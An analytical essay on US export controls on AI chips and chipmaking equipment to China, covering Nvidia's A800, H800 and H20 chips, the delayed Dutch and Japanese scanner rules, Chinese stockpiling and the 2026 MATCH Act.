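BIS acted alone in restricting chipmaking machines. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the rule as a set of unilateral controls meant to freeze China's advanced chip production, which is hard for one country to do when Japan and the Netherlands sell similar equipment. Rasser and Wolf, who supported the rule, thought that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines within months. Chinese factories might then have had equivalent machines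 as early as 2023. Dutch and Japanese engineers could also keep servicing those factories after the Americans left.

In that case American companies would lose sales and China would lose very little. Foreign firms would learn to design American parts out of their products, which would weaken the foreign direct product rule in every later dispute. An early announcement would also prompt Chinese factories to buy from Dutch and Japanese suppliers before those governments acted. The International Center for Law & Economics puts China's share of ASML's sales at 29% in 2023, and Rasser and Wolf had put it at nearly 15% the year before.

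But the allies weren't moving while Washington waited. The Dutch government was willing to stop goods meant for the Chinese military, but it thought the danger from commercial chipmaking was too indirect. Japan was more sympathetic but had no incentive to act without the Netherlands. By restricting its own companies first, Washington showed that it would bear some of the cost. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then allowed up to nine months for an agreement, and the Netherlands agreed in March 2023, five months after the rule. Nobody can prove that the American move caused this, but the previous 21 months of talks had produced nothing.

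BIS had also limited the risk by restricting only American machines that had no foreign equivalent yet. Its rule also affected some Dutch business without Dutch consent. ASM International expected to lose 40% of its sales in China, which provided about 16% of its $1.7 billion revenue, for a loss of roughly $110 million a year.

BIS could limit chip sales without waiting for other governments, because the foreign direct product rule already covered chips made in Taiwan. It could have restricted chips in October 2022 and chipmaking machines once the allies had agreed. That might have spared American machine makers a few months of lost sales, but every Chinese chipmaker would have known that restrictions on machines were coming.

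### When AI becomes decisive

Much of this disagreement comes down to whether AI transforms military and economic power within a few years or takes a decade or more.

Amodei's case for controls depends on powerful AI arriving soon. In January 2025 he thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have the chips. If Chinese companies got them too, both countries would have the technology, and China might devote more of it to military use. If they didn't, the United States and its allies would have it alone, at least for a while, and a short lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He doubted that smuggling could close the gap, since it is far easier to hide $1 billion of purchases than $100 billion.

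In 2025 Amodei mainly wanted export controls to keep the American lead in AI, but by late 2026 he also wanted to use some of that lead to develop AI more cautiously. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies should slow down to make it safe. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also asked Washington to withhold both chips and chipmaking machines from China and to act against smuggling and remote access. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that the United States should maintain export controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety.

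Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, starts from the later date. As the International Center for Law & Economics summarises the view, the controls would then have cost American firms revenue and sped up China's independence. The center adds that China, like the United States, now relies on Taiwanese factories, which gives it a reason not to start a war over Taiwan that would wreck them. If the controls end that reliance, a war would hurt the United States more than China, and Chinese leaders might be more willing to risk one.

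Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, doubts that there will be a decisive moment. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, places him among those who see self-improving AI as another step in normal development. This group wants to keep China dependent on American computing. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI should run on American technology and that America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned, since China could still buy chips, but later and in smaller numbers. Nvidia would profit from such a policy, and Anthropic would profit from a stricter one.

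The near date looks more plausible now than it did in 2022. Rhodium Group judges that models able to build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close. It is much less clear that the first country to build them would stay ahead. Chinese companies have trained competitive models despite the chip limits, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. If a rival can match each advance within months, the exact date of the first breakthrough matters less, and the number of chips each country can run year after year matters more.

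### An illustration: acting in 2022 or in 2024

The better time to impose a control depends on when AI becomes decisive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in October 2022 China makes 10 units of AI chips a year and can import another 100. A control stops all imports, but it also speeds up Chinese production because buyers can no longer buy abroad. Chinese output grows by 60% a year under a control and by 20% a year without one. Washington can impose the control in October 2022 or October 2024, and it wants China to have as few chips as possible when AI becomes decisive.

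If Washington acts in 2022, China makes 16 units in the first year, 25.6 in the second, and so on. If it waits, China imports 200 units over two years, but its own industry makes only 12 units in the first year and 14.4 in the second before the faster growth begins. The table shows the total number of chips China has obtained since October 2022.

| AI becomes decisive in October of | Control in 2022 | Control in 2024 | Better for Washington |
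|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 226 | 2022 |
| 2026 | 148 | 286 | 2022 |
| 2027 | 253 | 345 | 2022 |
| 2028 | 421 | 440 | 2022, barely |
| 2029 | 689 | 591 | 2024 |
| 2032 | 2,905 | 1,837 | 2024 |

Acting early is much better than waiting if the date is 2026 or 2027, as Amodei expected, and much worse if it is 2032. Waiting lets China import a fixed 200 extra units, while acting early gives Chinese industry a head start that grows every year. From the second year on, Chinese factories make 44% less each year if Washington waits than if it acts at once.

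The crossover date depends heavily on the growth rates. If output under a control grows by 30% a year instead of 60%, acting in 2022 remains the better choice until 2035. If a control doesn't speed up Chinese production, acting early is better at every date. So people who agree about when AI will matter can still disagree about whether it was right to act in October 2022, because they have different views of how much the controls sped up Chinese production.

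Unlike in the example, real chips age, so those imported in 2023 would be worth little by 2029, which makes waiting look better. But China would also have used the two years to buy chipmaking machines, and its factories would then have grown faster after 2024 than the example assumes, which strengthens the case for acting in 2022. In Rhodium Group's forecasts, as in the example, the pace of Chinese production becomes the main unknown by 2030 under strict controls.

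The example also assumes that the control works. Suppose Washington acts in 2022 but China still imports 100 units a year for the first two years because sellers find a legal way round the limit, as they did with the A800, which was on offer within about a month of the October rule. Suppose too that Beijing and Chinese buyers respond to the warning anyway, so that domestic output grows by 60% a year. China then has 242 units by October 2024 and 621 by October 2028. At every date in the table, this leaky early control leaves China with more units than a tight control imposed two years later.

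## Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 chips, built to fit under the limit

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that reached its limits on both computing power and link speed, so Nvidia could keep selling the A100 in China by reducing either one. Reducing computing power would have made the chip worse at nearly everything, so Nvidia slowed the links.

The limit on chips took effect on 21 October 2022. On 7 November Nvidia confirmed that it was offering a new chip, the A800, which Chinese computer sellers were already advertising, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Nvidia had early notice because BIS had sent it a letter in late August requiring licences for the A100, the H100 and any future chip that matched the A100 in both computing power and link speed. eeNews Europe reported that Nvidia told Reuters the A800 went into production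 in the third quarter, so production may have begun before BIS published the rule.

### What the slower links cost

The A800 kept the A100's computing power and memory, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In March 2023 Nvidia slowed the H100's links in the same way and called the result the H800. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it.

Sources disagree about the H800's link speed. Data Center Dynamics reported that it was cut by about half, to around 300 gigabytes a second, and CSIS also gives 300. But the H100's links run at 900, so half would be 450, while 300 is half of the A100's speed. Engineers at DeepSeek, who trained models on the H800, later gave 400, which is probably right.

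The table compares these chips with the H20, which Nvidia designed for the next version of the limit. Density is total processing performance (TPP) per square millimetre.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Licence under 2022 limit | Licence under 2023 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
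| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

The H800 had more than three times the computing power of the A100, the chip BIS had set out to block. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the H800 did lose 64-bit performance, which matters for physics simulations, including those used in weapons design. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the loss made little difference to Chinese AI companies.

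Slow links do hurt training, because engineers spread a large model over many chips that must keep exchanging results. Suppose a training run on H100s spends 80% of its time computing and 20% waiting for the links. On H800s, the waiting takes 900/400 = 2.25 times as long, so the whole run takes

80 + 20 × 2.25 = 125,

or 25% longer. With the same split, a run on A800s takes 10% longer than on A100s. The 20% is an invented figure, and good engineers can reduce the loss by having the chips compute while data is in transit. A buyer could also make up for a 25% loss by buying 25% more chips.

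### The October 2023 revision

CSIS sorts the gaps in the controls between 2022 and 2024 into three kinds:

- technical gaps, where officials rely on a measure that buyers can easily work around
- legal circumvention, where companies stay within the letter of the rules, for instance by selling a chip just under a threshold
- illicit evasion, such as smuggling.

CSIS classifies the reliance on link speed as a technical gap and the A800 and H800 as legal circumvention. The two are hard to separate in practice, since Nvidia could sell the A800 only because BIS had put too much weight on link speed. Both problems require a better metric, unlike smuggling, which requires better enforcement.

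CSIS also says sellers could have understated a chip's link speed or let customers raise it after the sale. Letting customers raise it would have broken the rule, which covered any chip that was "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. Understated speeds were a more realistic worry, because BIS took both speed figures from the maker's manuals and brochures.

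By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips under its limit could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it restricted. It made three changes to its rules.

First, it dropped the link condition. The A800 and H800 were both above 4,800 in computing power, so they now needed licences. So did some chips that Nvidia had not designed for China, including the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers (Nvidia, 2023). Nvidia soon sold a slightly weaker version of that card in China.

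Second, BIS added the density test. If an A100, which has an area of about 826 square millimetres, were cut into two equal halves, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0. Since this is above 5.92 and the TPP is above 1,600, each half would need a licence. The 1,600 threshold applies only to dense chips, although CSIS describes the change as a cut in the limit from 4,800 to 1,600. Cutting the A100 into quarters would get round the test, because each quarter would have a TPP of 1,248. However, a buyer would need at least ten chips below 1,600 to match one H100, and would have to link them together.

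Third, BIS created a lower tier for data-centre chips below the main limit. A chip is in this tier if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is between 3.2 and 5.92. The seller must notify BIS before shipping to China, and the government has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

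BIS announced the revision on 17 October 2023 and planned to enforce it from 17 November. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had about $5 billion of Chinese orders at risk and was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied to its chips immediately, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. This cut the time for final shipments from a month to six days.

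### Why the H20 needed no licence

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres, so

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

density = 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9.

The H20 was 1.3% below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400 and 9% below that tier's alternative density limit of 3.2, so Nvidia didn't even have to notify BIS. Nvidia had kept the full-size H100 design and disabled most of its computing power. This helped the chip pass the density test because the idle silicon still counted as area.

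BIS no longer limited link speed and had never limited the memory speed of AI chips. Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links and 96 gigabytes of memory that was faster than the H100's.

Fast memory is especially useful for running a model after training. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training, from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all. For a single user, memory speed sets these ceilings:

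H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second.

So the H20 is about 19% faster here, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power. The H100 catches up when a company serves many users at once, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. In this simple calculation, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 simultaneous users. After that, its lower computing power limits it, as it does in training and in reading long prompts.

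A month before the revision, Gupta and Reddie (2023) pointed out in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* that transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots, depend heavily on memory speed because they do little arithmetic for the amount of data they read. BIS therefore had a published warning that a limit based on computing power would miss the importance of memory speed.

In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, the limit didn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese firms could no longer import the memory separately, but they could still buy 96 gigabytes of it inside every H20. Cleary Gottlieb's (2025) summary of the rules issued that winter shows that BIS also left the 2023 limits on processors in place.

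### April 2025

In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could do AI with it, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The trade press had published the H20's specifications the month before, but BIS did not act on the chip until sixteen months after her warning.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. BIS thus restored its limit on link speed eighteen months after dropping it, and limited an AI chip's memory speed for the first time. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025)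 reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

The requirement kept the H20 out of China for only about three months, because the administration said in July 2025 it would allow sales again.

### How long the gaps lasted and what China bought

The first gap lasted twelve months, from 21 October 2022 to 23 October 2023. The second lasted seventeen and a half months, until 9 April 2025, although Nvidia sold the H20 for only about the last fourteen.

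Nvidia doesn't publish the number of chips it sells in each country, so estimates start from revenue. Its data-centre business took in about $33 billion in the four quarters that roughly match the first gap. Nvidia said at the time that China and other restricted countries usually provided 20–25% of data-centre revenue, which would be $6.5–8 billion. If the average chip cost between $10,000 and $20,000, that would be 300,000 to 800,000 chips. The true number is probably in the lower half of that range, since the revenue includes networking equipment and sales to the other restricted countries.

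The evidence for the second gap is better. Most of the million or so downgraded Nvidia chips that China imported in 2024 were probably H20s. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter ending 27 April 2025, even though the licence requirement stopped shipments about ten weeks into it. At roughly $12,000 each, a price analysts gave in 2024, this comes to about 380,000 chips, which brings the total for the second gap to around 1.4 million.

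Some of those last purchases may have been stockpiling. heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025) reports that Chinese companies at first showed little interest in Nvidia's export chips. They ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models, and perhaps also because many people expected the Trump administration to restrict the chip.

An H100 has 6.7 times the computing power of an H20, so 1.4 million H20s supply about 210,000 H100-equivalents. The first gap may well have given China more computing power from fewer chips, since each H800 counts as a full H100 and each A800 as about a third of one. This conversion greatly understates the H20s' value for running models, where memory speed matters more.

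### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best-known product of the first gap. DeepSeek's technical report says the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. The report puts the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

Some people concluded from V3 that the export controls had failed because clever engineers had overcome them. Del Sozzo and colleagues call V3 an example of "countering restrictions with innovation", since DeepSeek found ways to compensate for the slow links. Others, including Dario Amodei, replied that DeepSeek could buy the H800 legally at the time, so V3 provides little evidence of how a tighter limit would work.

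The technical details support Amodei's reading. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15%, to manage communication between chips. They would have needed some of those units for the same job on an H100. The H800 had all of the H100's computing power, so their ingenuity only had to make up for a modest handicap.

If the October 2023 limits had applied a year earlier, the best legal chip would have been something like the H20. To finish the same training run in 57 days, DeepSeek would then have needed about

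2,048 × 6.7 ≈ 13,700 chips.

A rich company could have afforded this, but it would have cost far more than the run DeepSeek described. The 2,048 chips are also a poor measure of DeepSeek's resources, since it must have used many more of its reported 50,000 in the research that led to V3.

DeepSeek's use of the chips may also have been illegal. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that DeepSeek's V3 computer and a Tencent facility with H20s had probably broken a separate rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. That rule covers any system that can do 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. An H800 is rated at about 67 trillion, so 2,048 of them reach only about 137,000 trillion. The rule would cover DeepSeek's computer only if the company had at least 3,000 H800s close together,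 or if officials also counted the chip's specialised AI circuits, which are much faster at slightly lower precision.

### How quickly a fixed limit ages

At the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a doubling of 16-bit computing power every 17 months (1.43 years), Nvidia's best chip improves by

2^(1/1.43) − 1 ≈ 62%

in a year. It would have gained 62% during the first gap and doubled during the second.

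A fixed limit soon falls far behind the best chips. By 2025 Nvidia's B300 had 23.6 times the computing power of the H20. This figure exaggerates the disadvantage for Chinese buyers, because the H20 was much cheaper. Per dollar, the B300 offered only about five times as much computing power.

Memory has improved much more slowly than computing power, with size and speed doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over five years, computing power grows about elevenfold and memory speed less than threefold, so each unit of memory speed has to support about four times as much computing. Memory speed therefore holds back more and more of the work, but a limit on computing power alone doesn't restrict it. The H20 had only slightly more computing power than Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which had a TPP of 2,000, but the H20's memory was more than four times as fast.

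## Chipmaking machines withheld early and late

An AI chip loses most of its value in a few years, but a lithography machine can print chips for well over a decade, so selling machines to China for a year too long has longer-lasting effects than doing the same with chips. The United States and its allies blocked sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China before ASML had delivered any there. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, one generation older, stayed on sale for another four or five years, and by 2026 Chinese factories had more than 300 of them.

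### Why EUV was easier to stop

In 2019 ASML was about to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC planned to develop its EUV process with European research labs, according to industry sources in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The Dutch government cancelled the export licence for SMIC's machine that July, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, and reached an informal agreement with Washington in early 2020.

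The control on EUV machines was easy to impose. Only ASML made them, so only the Dutch government had to act. Because EUV was already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, the government only had to refuse a licence. No Chinese factory was using EUV yet, so ASML had no existing Chinese EUV business to lose.

The DUV machines that matter most are immersion scanners, which put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to print finer patterns. Chinese factories used them to make many kinds of ordinary chips, and ASML earned billions of euros a year from China. Nikon made them too, so Japan also had to agree to restrict exports. The Wassenaar list didn't cover immersion scanners, so the Dutch and Japanese governments had to write new rules.

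| In effect | Government | What it restricted | Months after the US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machine for SMIC | 39 months before |
| 7 October 2022 | United States | American machines for advanced factories | 0 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment | 9½ |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Newer immersion scanners (NXT:2000i and later) | 11 |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Older immersion scanners (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | 23 |

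In practice, the delay was longer than 11 months even for the newer scanners, because ASML held licences that let it ship them until the end of 2023. BIS closed part of the remaining gap in its October 2023 revision by claiming authority over sales of the 1970i and 1980i to advanced Chinese factories. Other Chinese factories could still buy these models without a licence until the Dutch rule of September 2024.

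### How SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without EUV

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 to stop it from making chips at 10 nanometres and below. (These figures name generations of chips and no longer measure any part of them.) But BIS applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for such chips, and hardly any machine is. Industry sources told CSIS that factories can sometimes reuse over 90% of their equipment when they move from 14 nanometres to 10. Sellers pointed this out in their licence applications, and by April 2021 BIS had approved nearly $42 billion of sales to SMIC. Machines that American firms built in Singapore or Malaysia often needed no licence at all. BIS began refusing nearly all sales to SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021.

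So by December 2020 at the latest, American officials had seen the need to keep SMIC from making these chips. They also had reason to know that EUV wasn't essential, because TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips without it by 2018. The Dutch limits came 33 months after December 2020 for the newer scanners and 45 months after for the older ones.

The physics explains why DUV is enough, and why it is expensive. The narrowest line that a scanner can print in one exposure is about

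0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture.

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and 0.25 is a theoretical minimum that factories can approach but not beat. Immersion DUV uses light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, while standard EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and 0.33:

Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometres.

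Immersion DUV can print a line every 72 nanometres at best, with gaps as wide as the lines. The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip repeat about every 40 nanometres. To print wires that close together, SMIC uses multiple patterning, which builds up one layer through several rounds of printing or etching, with later rounds adding lines between the earlier ones. Huawei has filed patents on quadruple patterning, which Fortune (2026) reports might let it make still more advanced chips without EUV.

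Every extra round takes machine time and gives the factory another chance to misalign the pattern or add a defect. Take an invented chip with 20 fine layers, and suppose that each round leaves 99.5% of the chips unharmed. With one round per layer, the share of good chips is

0.995^20 ≈ 90%.

With three rounds per layer, it is

0.995^60 ≈ 74%,

and each scanner finishes only a third as many layers a day. If a less experienced factory manages 98% per round, three rounds leave it with only 30% good chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for its most advanced processes, and that its share of working chips was less than a third of TSMC's.

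SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips were for cryptocurrency mining and were simpler than phone processors. It was selling them by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier. On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made with an improved 7-nanometre process. SMIC had been working on that process since at least early 2020. The American machines SMIC used dated from before October 2022, according to people quoted by Fortune (2024).

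With the phone, Huawei also overcame a control that had worked for a while. In August 2020, BIS had cut the company off from nearly all advanced chips made with American technology. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year. Three years after the cutoff, it again had an advanced processor of its own, though CSIS reports that Huawei expected to put the new chips in only about 20 million phones in 2023.

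CSIS concludes that the American rule of October 2022, and especially the Dutch and Japanese rules, needed to come earlier to achieve all their aims. That seems right for the 7-nanometre process itself, which SMIC already had. But the allied rules could still have limited how many chips SMIC made, because it needs many scanners to do three or four rounds per layer. How much they limited output depends on what Chinese factories bought before the rules took effect.

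### What China bought during the delay

ASML's quarterly accounts show the rush. China's share of its machine sales was 8% in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second, 46% in the third and 39% in the fourth. It was 49% in each of the first two quarters of 2024. ASML sold about €6.4 billion of machines to China in 2023, nearly three times as much as in 2022.

Chinese customs data also show that imports of chipmaking equipment from all countries rose 14% in 2023, to almost $40 billion. In December 2023, the last month of ASML's licences for the newer scanners, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography machines from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

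Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML said that many of the machines it shipped in 2023 filled older orders, which it had delayed while serving customers elsewhere, and that most were for making less advanced chips. China was also building many ordinary factories. But in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS takes this as confirmation that many machines had not yet been installed.

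TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses* reports that two memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), have enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. This version of a Financial Times claim doesn't cover SMIC, or the etching and deposition machines that a factory also needs, so reports in September 2026 that chipmakers held about three years' supply of foreign equipment exaggerate what is known. The machines will also need parts and maintenance throughout those three years.

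A report described in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) gives a broader estimate. It counts 343 immersion scanners in China, including 270 ASML machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. Many of these belong to factories that make memory or ordinary chips, so the figure reflects what China could do if it reassigned machines, rather than how many make AI chips today.

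### Chinese machines in 2026

China began making its own immersion scanners in quantity in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026) identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose staff Aishengna has reportedly absorbed, expects to make 12 in 2026, according to TNW. The two figures for 2026 may describe the same project, since the companies share an address.

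These machines are well behind ASML's. The scanner that SMIC has been testing since September 2025 resembles an ASML model from 2008, and SMIC hopes to use it in production from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. UBS analysts put Chinese lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Chinese firms also have trouble building a light source that stays stable at high power. At 20 machines a year, China would need about 17 years to replace the 343 scanners it has.

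Forecasts of when the gap will close vary widely. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expected China to make immersion scanners on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the news from Shanghai a month later as an embarrassment for that forecast. But a handful of machines that still need testing isn't commercial scale, and JP Morgan's analysts made much the same point to their clients. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and SMIC uses them for real production, the forecast will look too slow.

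China is further from producing its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2028 would be nine years after the Dutch cancelled SMIC's licence.

Chinese firms have done much better with other machines. CSIS gives two estimates of their share of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023, 9.6% and 15%. Almost all of the equipment they supplied was for older types of chip. According to Reuters, by the end of 2025 Beijing was requiring chipmakers adding capacity to use at least 50% domestic equipment, with exceptions for advanced lines. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC is aiming for 70%, but that its most advanced memory still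 depends on foreign machines.

A high overall share of domestic equipment can hide total dependence on foreign lithography. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts lithography at nearly 25% of world spending on chipmaking equipment in the year it covers. At that share, a factory could buy 75% of its equipment by value from domestic suppliers and still import every scanner.

### Servicing, spare parts and unlisted factories

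The American rule of October 2022 was meant to push Chinese factories back to older chips as well as stop them from advancing. This worked on YMTC, which gave up plans for a new 232-layer memory chip, at least for a time. It didn't work on SMIC, probably in part because Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China after American engineers had left.

Chinese factories can also improve the scanners they already own. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* reports that they buy better wafer stages, lenses and sensors through secondary channels and hire independent engineers to fit them. Some factories have also bought used scanners from other countries, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm. A limit based on a scanner's performance when it leaves ASML does little to prevent either practice.

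Some factories that BIS hasn't listed can still import foreign machines. SemiAnalysis, an American chip research firm, describes two neighbouring buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them. One is on the Entity List and works on advanced chips, while the other can import foreign machines because it officially makes only older chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

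A countrywide ban on a type of machine avoids this problem because it applies to every buyer. But it needs the support of every country that makes the machine, and it also affects factories that really do make chips for cars and washing machines.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act to close these gaps. The original text, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would ban sales of every immersion scanner to China, whatever its performance, except to existing foreign-owned factories. It would also end servicing at advanced factories and at any plant connected with certain firms, including Huawei and SMIC. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the United States would claim legal authority over their companies' machines on the basis that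 they contain American technology.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. A substitute prepared for that meeting, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave allies 240 days instead of 150 and replaced flat denial of licences with a presumption of denial. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days in the original and 60 in the substitute, so the maximum wait rose from 240 days to 300. Both texts acknowledge that Chinese firms might use an extension to stockpile more machines.

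In December congressional leaders agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on 8 December that the House could vote that week. The Dutch trade minister flew to Washington the next day to lobby against the act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that €5–7 billion of ASML's sales in China were at risk. If that figure is annual, a 240-day wait would let ASML sell another €3.3–4.6 billion of machines even without a rush.

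A ban on sales would be slow to have much effect on the memory makers. If CXMT and YMTC really have stockpiled three years' worth of machines, they won't run short until about 2029. The ban would then hold them back for only a year or so if Chinese scanners are good enough by 2030, as some forecasters expect, but for five years or more if the scanners aren't good enough until the mid-2030s. SMIC might run short sooner, but nobody has published an estimate of its stockpile.

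Ending servicing would have a quicker effect and is the only part of the bill that applies to machines China already has, so it would partly make up for the late Dutch and Japanese rules.

In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry, thinks a servicing ban would be a disaster for Washington. ASML would have to abandon about 350 scanners worth over $25 billion. Chinese toolmakers could then take them apart and, more importantly, collect their operating data, which ASML uses to design improvements and which even the factories can't see. The engineer would rather keep selling China some immersion scanners, reasoning that no Chinese rival can break into a market that ASML already serves. Nikon still can't get its machines into advanced factories, even though they are as good as ASML's in the engineer's view.

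The data argument is serious, but the danger is probably smaller than the article suggests. Independent engineers in China are already opening up ASML's scanners to upgrade them. Engineers also can't learn how to polish the lenses by taking a machine apart, and Yuliangsheng apparently still relies on Zeiss for those. Nikon is also a weak comparison, because its customers can choose ASML, while Beijing can order a Chinese factory to use a worse machine.

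### Did the controls create China's toolmakers?

Critics say the controls gave Chinese toolmakers more customers, as they did for Chinese chip designers. A factory loses money on every wafer that an unproven machine ruins, so it has little reason to try one while it can buy a reliable foreign machine. CSET finds that American and allied controls accelerated China's push to make its own equipment. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that restrictions that force factories to work with local scanner makers could help them improve "much faster than expected".

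CSIS replies that China was trying to replace foreign machines long before the controls. A government plan of September 2015 called for Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and Chinese EUV machines by 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main American rule. Chinese companies came to dominate solar cells and electric cars even though the United States did not restrict them, partly because foreign firms such as Tesla trained their suppliers and staff. Chinese toolmakers could also generally buy American parts and hire American experts until the controls took that help away in October 2022. CSIS finds that research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly in the last two years of its data.

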